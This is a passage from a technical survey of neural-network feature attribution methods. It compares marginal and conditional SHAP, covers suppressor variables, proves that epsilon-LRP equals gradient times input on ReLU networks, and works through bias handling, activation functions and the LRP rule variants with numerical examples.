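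Sundararajan and Najmi objected to the unequal shares this formula can produce. In their example, the model adds two features, each equal to 1 or 2. The value 2 has probability $p$ for the first feature and $q$ for the second, so the attributions at the input $(2,2)$ are $1-p$ and $1-q$. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ they are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model is symmetric in the two features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from average. This reply seems right, because SHAP divides up that deviation.

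Conditional SHAP uses $\mathbb E[X_j\mid X_S=x_S]$ where marginal SHAP uses $\mathbb E[X_j]$. The linear formula still holds if knowing some features never changes the expected value of the others, which independence guarantees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) starts its proof of the formula from the conditional value function and replaces the conditional means with unconditional ones in the next line. This replacement is valid only under a condition such as independence.

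Independent features are sufficient for the two kinds of SHAP to agree on a linear model, but a slightly weaker condition is enough. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions yield different Shapley values whenever the features are not mutually independent, which is too strong. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero, the two coordinates are dependent because the first determines the size of the second. But the first doesn't determine the sign of the second, so the expected value of the second given the first is still zero, and the two kinds of SHAP agree on a linear model.

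The formula is older than SHAP. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, trace it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), who perturbed every subset of the features in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. Early Shapley-based methods of this kind assume independent features, according to Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) in *Causal Shapley Values*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the linear case Linear SHAP. They defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. As Janzing and colleagues explain, they then assumed independence to approximate it by the marginal expectation, which is much easier to compute.

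*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists feature independence and model linearity as the assumptions behind Lundberg and Lee's approximations. Linear SHAP needs feature independence to compute the conditional values, but not the marginal values.

### Two correlated features

A two-feature case shows how far apart the two versions can be. Let the features be jointly Gaussian with zero means, unit variances and correlation $r$, and let $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Given $x_1$, the expected value of the second feature is $rx_1$, and given $x_2$, the expected value of the first is $rx_2$. The conditional value function is therefore

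$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=w_1x_1+w_2rx_1,\quad v(\{2\})=w_2x_2+w_1rx_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

Feature 1 changes the value by $w_1x_1+w_2rx_1$ if it comes first and by $w_1x_1-w_1rx_2$ if it comes second. The average of the two is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_1=w_1x_1+\frac r2\,(w_2x_1-w_1x_2).$$

The value for feature 2 is $w_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so the total is unchanged. The first part of the correction gives feature 1 half the credit for what it predicts about feature 2, and the second part subtracts half of what feature 2 predicts about feature 1. Heskes and colleagues derive a more general version with arbitrary means.

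Now let the model ignore the second feature, with $w=(1,0)$, and take $r=0.8$ and $x=(1,1)$. Conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1=1+0.4\,(0-1)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=0+0.4=0.4,$$

while marginal SHAP gives $(1,0)$. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale and occlusion from the mean also give $(1,0)$.

The correction is zero if $r=0$ or if $w_2x_1=w_1x_2$. For $f=x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, for example, both kinds of SHAP give $(1,1)$ at every correlation, so a test at that input would wrongly suggest that correlation makes no difference.

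In simulations, Chen and colleagues used $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$. With independent features, both versions give $(1,2,3)$. If only features 2 and 3 are correlated, with correlation $r$, the formula above gives them $2+r/2$ and $3-r/2$, so at $r=0.9$ they are nearly equal (2.45 and 2.55). The conditional version takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because it needs conditional means for every subset and each added feature doubles the number of subsets.

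### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP. In their main example, the model is $f=x_1$, and the data contain two binary features that are always equal, with each value occurring half the time. At $(1,1)$, the output is $1/2$ above its average. Marginal SHAP assigns all of this difference to feature 1, but conditional SHAP assigns $1/4$ to each feature, even though the model does not depend on feature 2.

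They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To measure the causal effect of one input, an experimenter should set that input and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without adjusting them to match. This procedure gives the marginal expectation. On this view, the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software was already the right definition, and replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes the method worse.

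Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone measurements of human activity. Marginal SHAP had smaller errors, but they measured error against $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i])$, which is the exact marginal SHAP value. Sampling noise was therefore the only possible source of error for that version. The experiments show how much the two versions differ on real data but not which is right.

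Marginal SHAP is often criticised for evaluating the model on impossible inputs, such as a 2-metre adult who weighs 45 kilograms. This is harmless for a linear model, because its attributions depend on the background data only through the feature means. A neural network's output on such inputs may be arbitrary, because training didn't constrain it there.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its mean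 lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The example still shows that marginal values can identify which features to change to lower the model's prediction.

In their second case, they took gene expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. Nothing in the test's design favoured either version. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, which itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

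Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality using four features and data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute its developers removed. The drawback is that adding body mass index to the list of features to explain changed the attributions to the model's four inputs.

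Heskes and colleagues reject both marginal and conditional SHAP as causal explanations of events in the world. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and two days, one in autumn and one in winter, both reach 13 °C. Marginal SHAP gives the two predictions the same explanation, although 13 °C is warm for winter. Conditional SHAP takes the season into account, but it would also credit a feature that only shares a common cause with temperature. Their causal Shapley values average the model's output over the values the absent features would take if someone set the present ones.

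In the example with $w=(1,0)$ and $r=0.8$, the causal Shapley values depend on where the correlation comes from. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 to 0.8, and the values are $(0.6,0.4)$, as in conditional SHAP. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a third factor causes both, setting feature 2 doesn't change feature 1, and the values are $(1,0)$, as in marginal SHAP. The data are the same in all three cases, so they can't determine which values are correct.

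Gradient methods can follow causal links too. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sends the integration path along a causal graph, so that a feature also receives credit for its effects on other features. If feature 2 causes feature 1 in the same example, with a linear effect of 0.8, the formula with a zero baseline gives 0.8 to feature 2 and the remaining 0.2 to feature 1. A Shapley variant that always switches causes on before their effects gives the same split. So gradient and Shapley methods can still agree when they take dependence into account, provided they do so in the same way. Michiels and colleagues call the practice contested, but preferable for learning how the data arose.

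### Curves and products

For models that are not linear, marginal SHAP and the mean baseline can separate. Take an additive model, $f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$. Switching on feature $i$ replaces $\mathbb E[g_i(X_i)]$ with $g_i(x_i)$, whichever features are already on, so marginal SHAP gives

$$g_i(x_i)-\mathbb E[g_i(X_i)].$$

Again, the features need not be independent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko report that their method reduces to the usual explanation of additive models. With a mean baseline, the Shapley value is instead $g_i(x_i)-g_i(\mathbb E[X_i])$. The two values differ by $\mathbb E[g_i(X_i)]-g_i(\mathbb E[X_i])$, which is the same for every input and is zero when $g_i$ is a straight line.

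For $g_i(t)=t^2$ the difference is the variance of the feature, which can be large enough to change the ranking of the features. Let $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$, with zero means and variances of 1 and 9. At the input $(2,3)$, a mean baseline gives $(4,9)$ and marginal SHAP gives $(3,0)$. The second feature adds 9 to the output at this input, which is also its average contribution, so it contributes nothing to the deviation from the average output.

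Expected gradients, a method described by Michiels and colleagues, removes the discrepancy by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from a distribution. On an additive model, each baseline $x'$ contributes $g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i)$, and averaging these contributions over the data gives exactly marginal SHAP.

Products behave differently, and here independence does matter to marginal SHAP. For $f=x_1x_2$ with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the value functions under marginal SHAP and the mean baseline are:

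| Present features | Marginal SHAP | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none | $\mathbb E[X_1X_2]$ | $\mu_1\mu_2$ |
| feature 1 | $x_1\mu_2$ | $x_1\mu_2$ |
| feature 2 | $\mu_1x_2$ | $\mu_1x_2$ |
| both | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ |

For the model $f(x)=x_1x_2$, mean-baseline Shapley values and marginal SHAP differ only in the value they assign to the empty coalition, which is $\mu_1\mu_2$ for the mean baseline and $E[x_1x_2]$ for marginal SHAP. If the features are independent, these values are equal and the two methods agree at every input. The same holds for any sum of products of distinct features, as long as the features are mutually independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, $E[x_1x_2]$ exceeds $\mu_1\mu_2$ by their covariance, and each feature's marginal SHAP value is lower than its mean-baseline value by half the covariance. With zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the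 attributions at $(1,1)$ are $(0.5,0.5)$ with the mean baseline and $(0.1,0.1)$ with marginal SHAP.

Heskes and colleagues work out a related case, the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. As a polynomial it is $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. Suppose each feature is 1 half the time and the two are equal in 70% of rows. At $(0,0)$, marginal and conditional SHAP both give $-0.15$ to each feature, while a mean baseline of one half gives $-0.25$. The marginal and conditional value functions differ when one feature is present, but the difference cancels by symmetry. On a linear model with correlated features, by contrast, marginal SHAP matches the mean baseline and conditional SHAP can differ from both.

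### Suppressor variables: agreement on a feature unrelated to the target

Even when all the methods agree, people can draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Suppose a sensor records a signal $z$, which is 1 or −1, plus noise $\eta$ with mean zero, while a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=z.$$

The model recovers the signal perfectly. The second feature is statistically independent of the signal, but subtracting it cancels the noise in the first, which makes it what statisticians call a suppressor variable. If $z=1$ and $\eta=3$, the input is $(4,3)$, and marginal SHAP gives $(4,-3)$. Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP give the same values, as do Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale and occlusion with a zero baseline. All of these methods assign −3 to the suppressor, although it carries no information about the signal on its own.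 *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction to show that the weights $(1,-1)$ make the two features look equally important.

Wilming and colleagues analysed a noisier version, in which the two features' noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights proportional to $1$ and $-cs_1/s_2$. The suppressor's weight is nonzero whenever the noise is correlated, so marginal SHAP and the gradient methods attribute part of the score to it. (The paper prints a quadratic expression for Integrated Gradients, but the correct result is the usual linear one, which is also nonzero unless the suppressor is at its baseline value.)

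The suppressor can even have the larger weight. With $c=-0.8$, $s_1^2=1$ and $s_2^2=0.15$, the weights are about 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor, and Wilming and colleagues warn that a user might consider the suppressor twice as important. Contributions are less misleading here, because the suppressor varies so little that its typical marginal SHAP value is about 0.35, compared with 0.62 for the informative feature.

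Conditional SHAP still gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution. The suppressor contributes nothing when it is added first, because knowing it alone leaves the expected score at zero, but it contributes when added second because it corrects the estimate of the noise in feature 1. For $c=0.8$ and $s_1=s_2=1$, at the input $(2,1)$, the formulas of Wilming and colleagues give about 0.99 for feature 1 and −0.05 for the suppressor, compared with 1.56 and −0.62 for marginal SHAP. At $(2,0)$ the suppressor is at its mean, so marginal SHAP gives it zero, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.26.

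*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. A large breakfast gets a negative conditional Shapley value for the probability of diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. A careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. When the paper treats the glucose value as set by intervention instead of observed, breakfast loses its importance.

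But the model does use the suppressor. Raising $x_2$ by 1 with $x_1$ fixed lowers the output of $x_1-x_2$ by 1. Removing the suppressor also makes predictions worse, as Wilming and colleagues themselves calculate. Janzing and colleagues ask how a model's inputs affect its output, and by that standard a zero attribution to the suppressor would be an error.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that most attribution methods look for features a model uses, but question what "using" a feature means. If the noise rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and the output doesn't change. The model depends on the input $x_2$ so that its output won't depend on the noise. The attribution $(4,-3)$ shows the dependence on $x_2$ but not the independence from the noise.

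The distinction matters when people act on attributions. Haufe and colleagues imagine a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another feature, and an auditor can't tell which from the weight alone. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) notes that an image watermark acting purely as a suppressor could receive high importance even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but says the effect on real applications is hard to estimate.

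Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor in the model of Wilming and colleagues. But a method that scores each feature by its own association with the target can miss interactions. If the target is the XOR of two independent fair coin flips, knowing one flip doesn't change the probability of either answer, but knowing both determines the answer. Martin and Haufe use the product of two fair flips coded 0 and 1 as their example, which doesn't quite work because learning that one flip is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from a quarter to a half.

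## ReLU networks: why relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input

On a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ equals gradient times input, even though its definition contains no derivatives. The two methods differ when $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter, when the network has other activation functions, or when the software applies a different propagation rule. Bach and colleagues present relevance propagation as a more general principle than differentiation because it also works for activation functions that have no derivative.

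### The modified chain rule

The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to a feature by multiplying the weights and the activation functions' slopes $h'(z)$ along each path from the feature to the output, then summing over the paths. Ancona and colleagues replace $h'(z)$ with another function of $z$, the unit's summed input or pre-activation. Their Proposition 1 states that epsilon-LRP equals the feature's value times this modified derivative when that function is $h(z)/z$.

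To prove it, let $D_j$ be the modified derivative of the output with respect to unit $j$. It is 1 at the output unit, and below that

$$D_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{h(z_j)}{z_j}\,D_j .$$

The claim is that every unit's relevance is $R_j=a_jD_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance starts as $f(x)$, the output unit's own activation. Now suppose it holds for all the units in one layer. With $\varepsilon$ negligible, the relevance in the layer below is

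$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_jD_j=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}\,\frac{h(z_j)}{z_j}\,D_j=a_iD_i .$$

The claim therefore carries down one layer at a time until it reaches the features, where it reads $R_i=x_iD_i$.

For a ReLU, $h(z)/z$ and the derivative $h'(z)$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so $D_i$ is the ordinary derivative and epsilon-LRP is gradient times input. This is the first part of Proposition 3 in the same paper. At a hidden ReLU with $z$ exactly 0, both methods pass back 0 provided the software sets the derivative there to 0, as most software does. A linear output unit at exactly 0 is still an exception, as it was for linear models.

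A network with two hidden units shows the cancellation in numbers:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At $(2,1)$ the hidden units output 2 and 1, and $F=6-2=4$. The output unit passes relevance 6 to the first hidden unit and −2 to the second. The first unit's pre-activation of 2 is the sum of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias, so it passes 6 to $x_1$, 3 to $x_2$ and −3 to the bias. The second unit's pre-activation of 1 is the sum of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so it passes −4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ receives $6-4=2$ and $x_2$ receives $3+2=5$.

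The gradient gives the same result more quickly. Both hidden units are on at this input, and as long as they stay on, $F=x_1+5x_2-3$. The derivatives are 1 and 5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 5. The input determines which ReLUs are on, and with those fixed, the network is a linear model with an intercept, for which epsilon-LRP gives weight times input.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, described the network this way, as generating a separate linear function for each data point. They also proved the identity by induction for networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several activations. The identity holds for max-pooling because the gradient and the relevance both go entirely to the unit with the largest activation. Shrikumar and colleagues had published a proof earlier the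 same year. They wrote out two consecutive layers and noticed that the activation between them cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Ancona and colleagues added a version for arbitrary activation functions. The argument also covers convolutions, average pooling and skip connections, because they are all linear.

Shrikumar and colleagues relied on this identity in their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT. They knew of no LRP software that ran on GPUs, so they compared DeepLIFT with gradient times input instead.

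The identity also means that the sharpness of an LRP heatmap can come from the image itself. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, the LRP maps were very sharp, partly because black background pixels have the value 0 and so get 0 attribution. The maps deteriorated as the noise grew, while the raw gradient stayed fairly stable.

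### Biases

Published accounts differ on whether the identity holds for networks with biases. Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, write that it fails when biases are present. They cite Ancona and colleagues, whose proposition proves equality with gradient times input on the sole condition that all nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proposition requires a network without biases only for its second result, equality with DeepLIFT from a zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey seem to have applied that requirement to the first result.

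The survey is wrong on this point if the denominator includes the bias. The proof above uses the bias only inside $z_j$ and never requires it to be zero. Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition that the denominator include the bias explicitly, and Kindermans and colleagues meet it by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also includes the bias in $z_j$ when it states the identity.

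The two running examples, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $f_b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2)$, confirm this at $(2,1)$. In $f$ the relevance and the pre-activation are both 1, so the features receive 2 and −1. In $f_b$ both are 0.8, and the features receive

$$\frac{2}{0.8}\times0.8=2,\qquad \frac{-1}{0.8}\times0.8=-1 .$$

The gradient is $(1,-1)$ in both networks, so gradient times input is also $(2,-1)$ in both.

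What the bias destroys is completeness. The attributions sum to 1 in both networks, but $f_b$ outputs only 0.8, and the bias absorbs the missing −0.2. For any ReLU network with a linear output,

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j},$$

where the second sum runs over all units and is the relevance that the biases absorb. In $F$ it is $-1\times3=-3$, the difference between the output of 4 and the features' total of 7. The biases can even absorb everything. In the earlier example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the ReLU is off, so the output unit's bias of 1 keeps all the relevance and the feature gets zero.

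Descriptions of LRP often leave out the relevance assigned to biases. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes relevance as neither created nor destroyed between layers, and Sarpong and Commey infer completeness from the same conservation property. Both statements are true only if the biases' shares count towards the total. FullGrad adds the bias terms to gradient times input so that the total equals $f(x)$.

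There is a version of LRP for which the survey's claim is correct. If a program leaves the bias out of the denominator, $f_b$ at $(2,1)$ gives

$$\frac{2}{1}\times0.8=1.6,\qquad \frac{-1}{1}\times0.8=-0.8 .$$

These numbers sum to the output of 0.8 but no longer equal gradient times input. Restoring the total can also make the attributions very large, because the contributions may nearly cancel while the bias keeps the unit active. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.5)$ at $(1.01,1)$, the output is 0.51 and the contributions sum to 0.01, so this version of the rule assigns 51.51 and −51. With the bias in the denominator, the attributions are 1.01 and −1.

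### When epsilon is not negligible

With the stabilizer restored, an active ReLU no longer passes on all the relevance it receives. It multiplies the relevance by

$$\frac{|z|}{|z|+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the unit in $f$ has $z=1$ and halves everything, giving $(1,-0.5)$. The stabilizer absorbs the rest.

The losses compound with depth. If every unit on a path has $|z|=4$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1, each layer keeps 80% of the relevance, and ten layers keep about 11%. A uniform loss of this kind would only rescale the heatmap. But units differ in $|z|$, so paths through weakly activated units lose more. In $F$ at $(2,1)$ with $\varepsilon=1$, the output unit keeps 4/5, the first hidden unit 2/3 and the second 1/2. The attributions change from $(2,5)$ to $(1.6,2.4)$, so $x_2$ now gets 1.5 times as much as $x_1$ instead of 2.5 times. (That 1.6 and 2.4 add up to the output is a coincidence.)

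A fixed $\varepsilon$ also makes the result depend on the network's parameterization. Multiplying a hidden ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, so gradient times input stays the same. But a unit that had $z=1$ now has $z=10$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ it keeps 91% of its relevance instead of 50%.

Some papers use values of $\varepsilon$ this large. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets $\varepsilon=1$ in the classification layer of its tissue-image networks. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), which trains networks by optimizing their heatmaps, uses epsilon-LRP because it differs from gradient times input. The paper reports that an earlier training method of this type converged better and made networks better at ignoring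 image backgrounds with a nonzero $\varepsilon$ than with $\varepsilon=0$ or gradient times input. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, all three options would have been equivalent on ReLU layers.

### Other activation functions

The proof works for any activation function with $h(z)/z=h'(z)$ wherever the derivative exists. This is the equation solved earlier for additive models, and its continuous solutions are linear on each side of zero. They include ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope below zero) and the absolute value. No continuous function outside this family works, because in a network with a single unit the two attributions are $x_iw_ih'(z)$ and $x_iw_ih(z)/z$, which are equal at every input only if $h'(z)=h(z)/z$.

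Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad, because it requires an activation that bends only at zero. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at $z=8$ its derivative is 0 and its ratio of output to input is $6/8=0.75$. Gradient times input therefore assigns zero to every input of that unit, while epsilon-LRP still passes relevance to them.

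For smooth functions the two slopes differ almost everywhere, and the size of the difference depends on $h(0)$. The table compares them for the hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid and softplus ($\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth approximation to the ReLU).

| Activation | Slope | $z=2$ | $z=0.01$ | $z=-0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | $h(z)/z$ | 0.482 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| tanh | $h'(z)$ | 0.071 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
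| Sigmoid | $h(z)/z$ | 0.440 | 50.25 | −49.75 |
| Sigmoid | $h'(z)$ | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Softplus | $h(z)/z$ | 1.063 | 69.8 | −68.8 |
| Softplus | $h'(z)$ | 0.881 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ is the average slope of the curve between 0 and $z$. It stays between 0 and 1 and approaches the derivative as $z$ approaches 0. Epsilon-LRP on a tanh network is therefore a reasonable method, but it differs from gradient times input. At $z=2$, where the unit has nearly saturated, epsilon-LRP passes back almost seven times as much as gradient times input does.

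The sigmoid and softplus are not zero at zero, so their ratios grow without limit as $z$ approaches zero unless a stabilizer is used, as the logistic regression example showed for the sigmoid. The ratios also change sign when $z$ does. Even with the stabilizer, a sigmoid's ratio can reach about $0.5/\varepsilon$, which is 500 for $\varepsilon=0.001$, and the ratios of two such units on the same path multiply. The attributions then depend mainly on which hidden units have $z$ near zero.

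Bach and colleagues had proposed the rule for tanh and ReLU, and they justified it partly by noting that both functions are zero at zero. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed on softplus networks as well as sigmoid ones, concentrating the attribution on a few pixels. Poor training is unlikely to be the cause, because these networks classified between 98.1% and 98.8% of the handwritten test digits correctly. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats the warning about functions with $h(0)\neq0$.

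The instability comes from how the network represents its function, not from the function itself. Because

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2),$$

one can replace every hidden sigmoid with a tanh unit, halve the weights on both sides of it and move the constant into the biases of the next layer. The outputs and gradients stay exactly the same. At $z=0.01$, though, the slope that epsilon-LRP uses falls from 50.25 to 0.25, because the constant half now belongs to a bias, which absorbs its share.

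Ancona and colleagues publish TensorFlow code that computes epsilon-LRP by overriding the derivative of each activation function, but it adds $\varepsilon$ to $z$ without matching the sign of $z$. This is harmless for ReLUs, which output zero when $z$ is negative. For a tanh unit with $z=-0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the code gives a slope of 1.16, whereas the rule as defined gives 0.77.

### Rules outside the identity

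LRP is a family of rules, and the identity covers only the epsilon rule. The most common alternatives treat positive and negative contributions differently. The alpha-beta rule, also from Bach and colleagues, normalizes the two groups separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^+}{\Sigma_j^+}-\beta\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^-}{\Sigma_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Here $[u]^+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $[u]^-$ is the absolute value of $u$ if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and $\Sigma_j^+$ and $\Sigma_j^-$ add up the positive and the negative contributions to unit $j$, including its bias. (Bach and colleagues give $\beta$ the opposite sign, so their condition is $\alpha+\beta=1$.) The z-plus rule is the case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, which ignores negative contributions.

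LRP-gamma is a compromise. It keeps a single denominator but strengthens the positive weights. For non-negative inputs,

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma[w_{ij}]^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma[w_{kj}]^+)+b_j+\gamma[b_j]^+}\,R_j .$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is the epsilon rule without its stabilizer. As *NoiseGrad* (2021) notes, the choice of $\gamma$ can favour positive attributions over negative ones. On $f$ at $(2,1)$ the formula gives

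$$\left(\frac{2+2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},\ \frac{-1}{1+2\gamma}\right),$$

which starts at $(2,-1)$ and moves towards the z-plus answer of $(1,0)$ as $\gamma$ grows. The table applies each rule to both running examples at the same input.

| Rule | $f$, output 1 | $f_b$, output 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon\to0$ | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | 1, −0.5 | 0.889, −0.444 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 1.333, −0.333 | 1.143, −0.286 |
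| Gamma, $\gamma=10$ | 1.048, −0.048 | 0.846, −0.038 |
| z-plus | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 2, −1 | 1.6, −0.667 |

In the last row, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, a common setting, matches gradient times input on $f$ only because the positive contribution happens to be twice the size of the negative one. At $(3,1)$, gradient times input is $(3,-1)$, but the alpha-beta rule gives $(4,-2)$.

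The z-plus rule's attributions sum to the output in both columns of the table, but they do so by hiding the effect of $x_2$, which lowers the output of $f$ from 2 to 1. Ancona and colleagues left a method based on this rule out of their comparison because it assumes that inputs contain no negative evidence. Their tests contradicted this assumption, since removing some features raised the output.

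Z-plus also does not reliably reject suppressor variables. In the earlier two-sensor example, where the suppressor $x_2$ records only noise, z-plus gives $x_2$ no relevance at the input $(4,3)$, where the attribution is $(1,0)$. If the noise is −3 instead of 3, the input is $(-2,-3)$ and $x_2$ makes the only positive contribution, so it receives all the relevance.

Practitioners often combine several rules in one network. The histopathology study used the epsilon rule in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* asks researchers to justify the rule they choose for each layer. The choice of rules matters when comparing methods, because "LRP" in a paper may refer to gradient times input or to something quite different.

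### Two games

The modified chain rule of Ancona and colleagues uses one slope per unit, so it doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule, which needs two: $\alpha\,h(z_j)/\Sigma_j^+$ for inputs with positive contributions and $\beta\,h(z_j)/\Sigma_j^-$ for the others. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and the alpha-beta rules as the results of two different games on the same ReLU network.

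In both games, two players move backwards from the output towards the features. In the first, the Stopping Game, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues at each unit. If the player continues, the game moves to a random unit in the layer below, with probability proportional to the absolute size of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. The best strategy is to continue exactly when the unit's pre-activation is positive, which reproduces the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Each walk has a numerical weight that undoes the scaling of the probabilities. The weighted visits to a feature on the first player's turn, minus those on the opponent's turn, equal the partial derivative. For $f$ at $(2,1)$, half the walks reach $x_1$ and half reach $x_2$, where the opponent has the turn. Each walk has weight 2, so the result is the gradient, $(1,-1)$.

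In the second game, the Routing Game, the players also choose where to go. Chance first selects the positive or the negative contributions with equal probability. A player then moves to an input in the selected group with probability proportional to that input's contribution. This is the best strategy because the game rewards a certain amount of randomness. With weights of $2\alpha$ and $2\beta$ for the two branches, the difference in visits times $f(x)$ equals the alpha-beta attribution.

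In the Stopping Game, the input determines only where walks end. In the Routing Game, it also determines which way they go, so the alpha-beta rules, which belong to this game, cannot in general equal the gradient times the input. A bias in the Stopping Game is a payment that affects whether a player continues. In the Routing Game, biases and the stabilizer absorb relevance because walks that reach them never return. Under this classification, epsilon-LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ belongs with the Stopping Game, because on a ReLU network it equals that game's result times the input.

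According to the paper, the architecture doesn't determine a unique game. For example, a skip connection adds the outputs of two branches, and relevance can be divided between them in different ways. Epsilon-LRP divides it in proportion to the two outputs, as gradient times input requires. The Routing Game's theorem sends half down each branch, purely by convention. The accompanying software sends the full amount down both, which in standard residual networks multiplies every attribution by the same power of two.

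## Homogeneous functions and the zero baseline: when one gradient equals an integrated gradient

On a ReLU network, gradient times input and epsilon-LRP agree because both depend on the network's slopes at the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, and these can change many times. If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, the slopes stay constant because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input.

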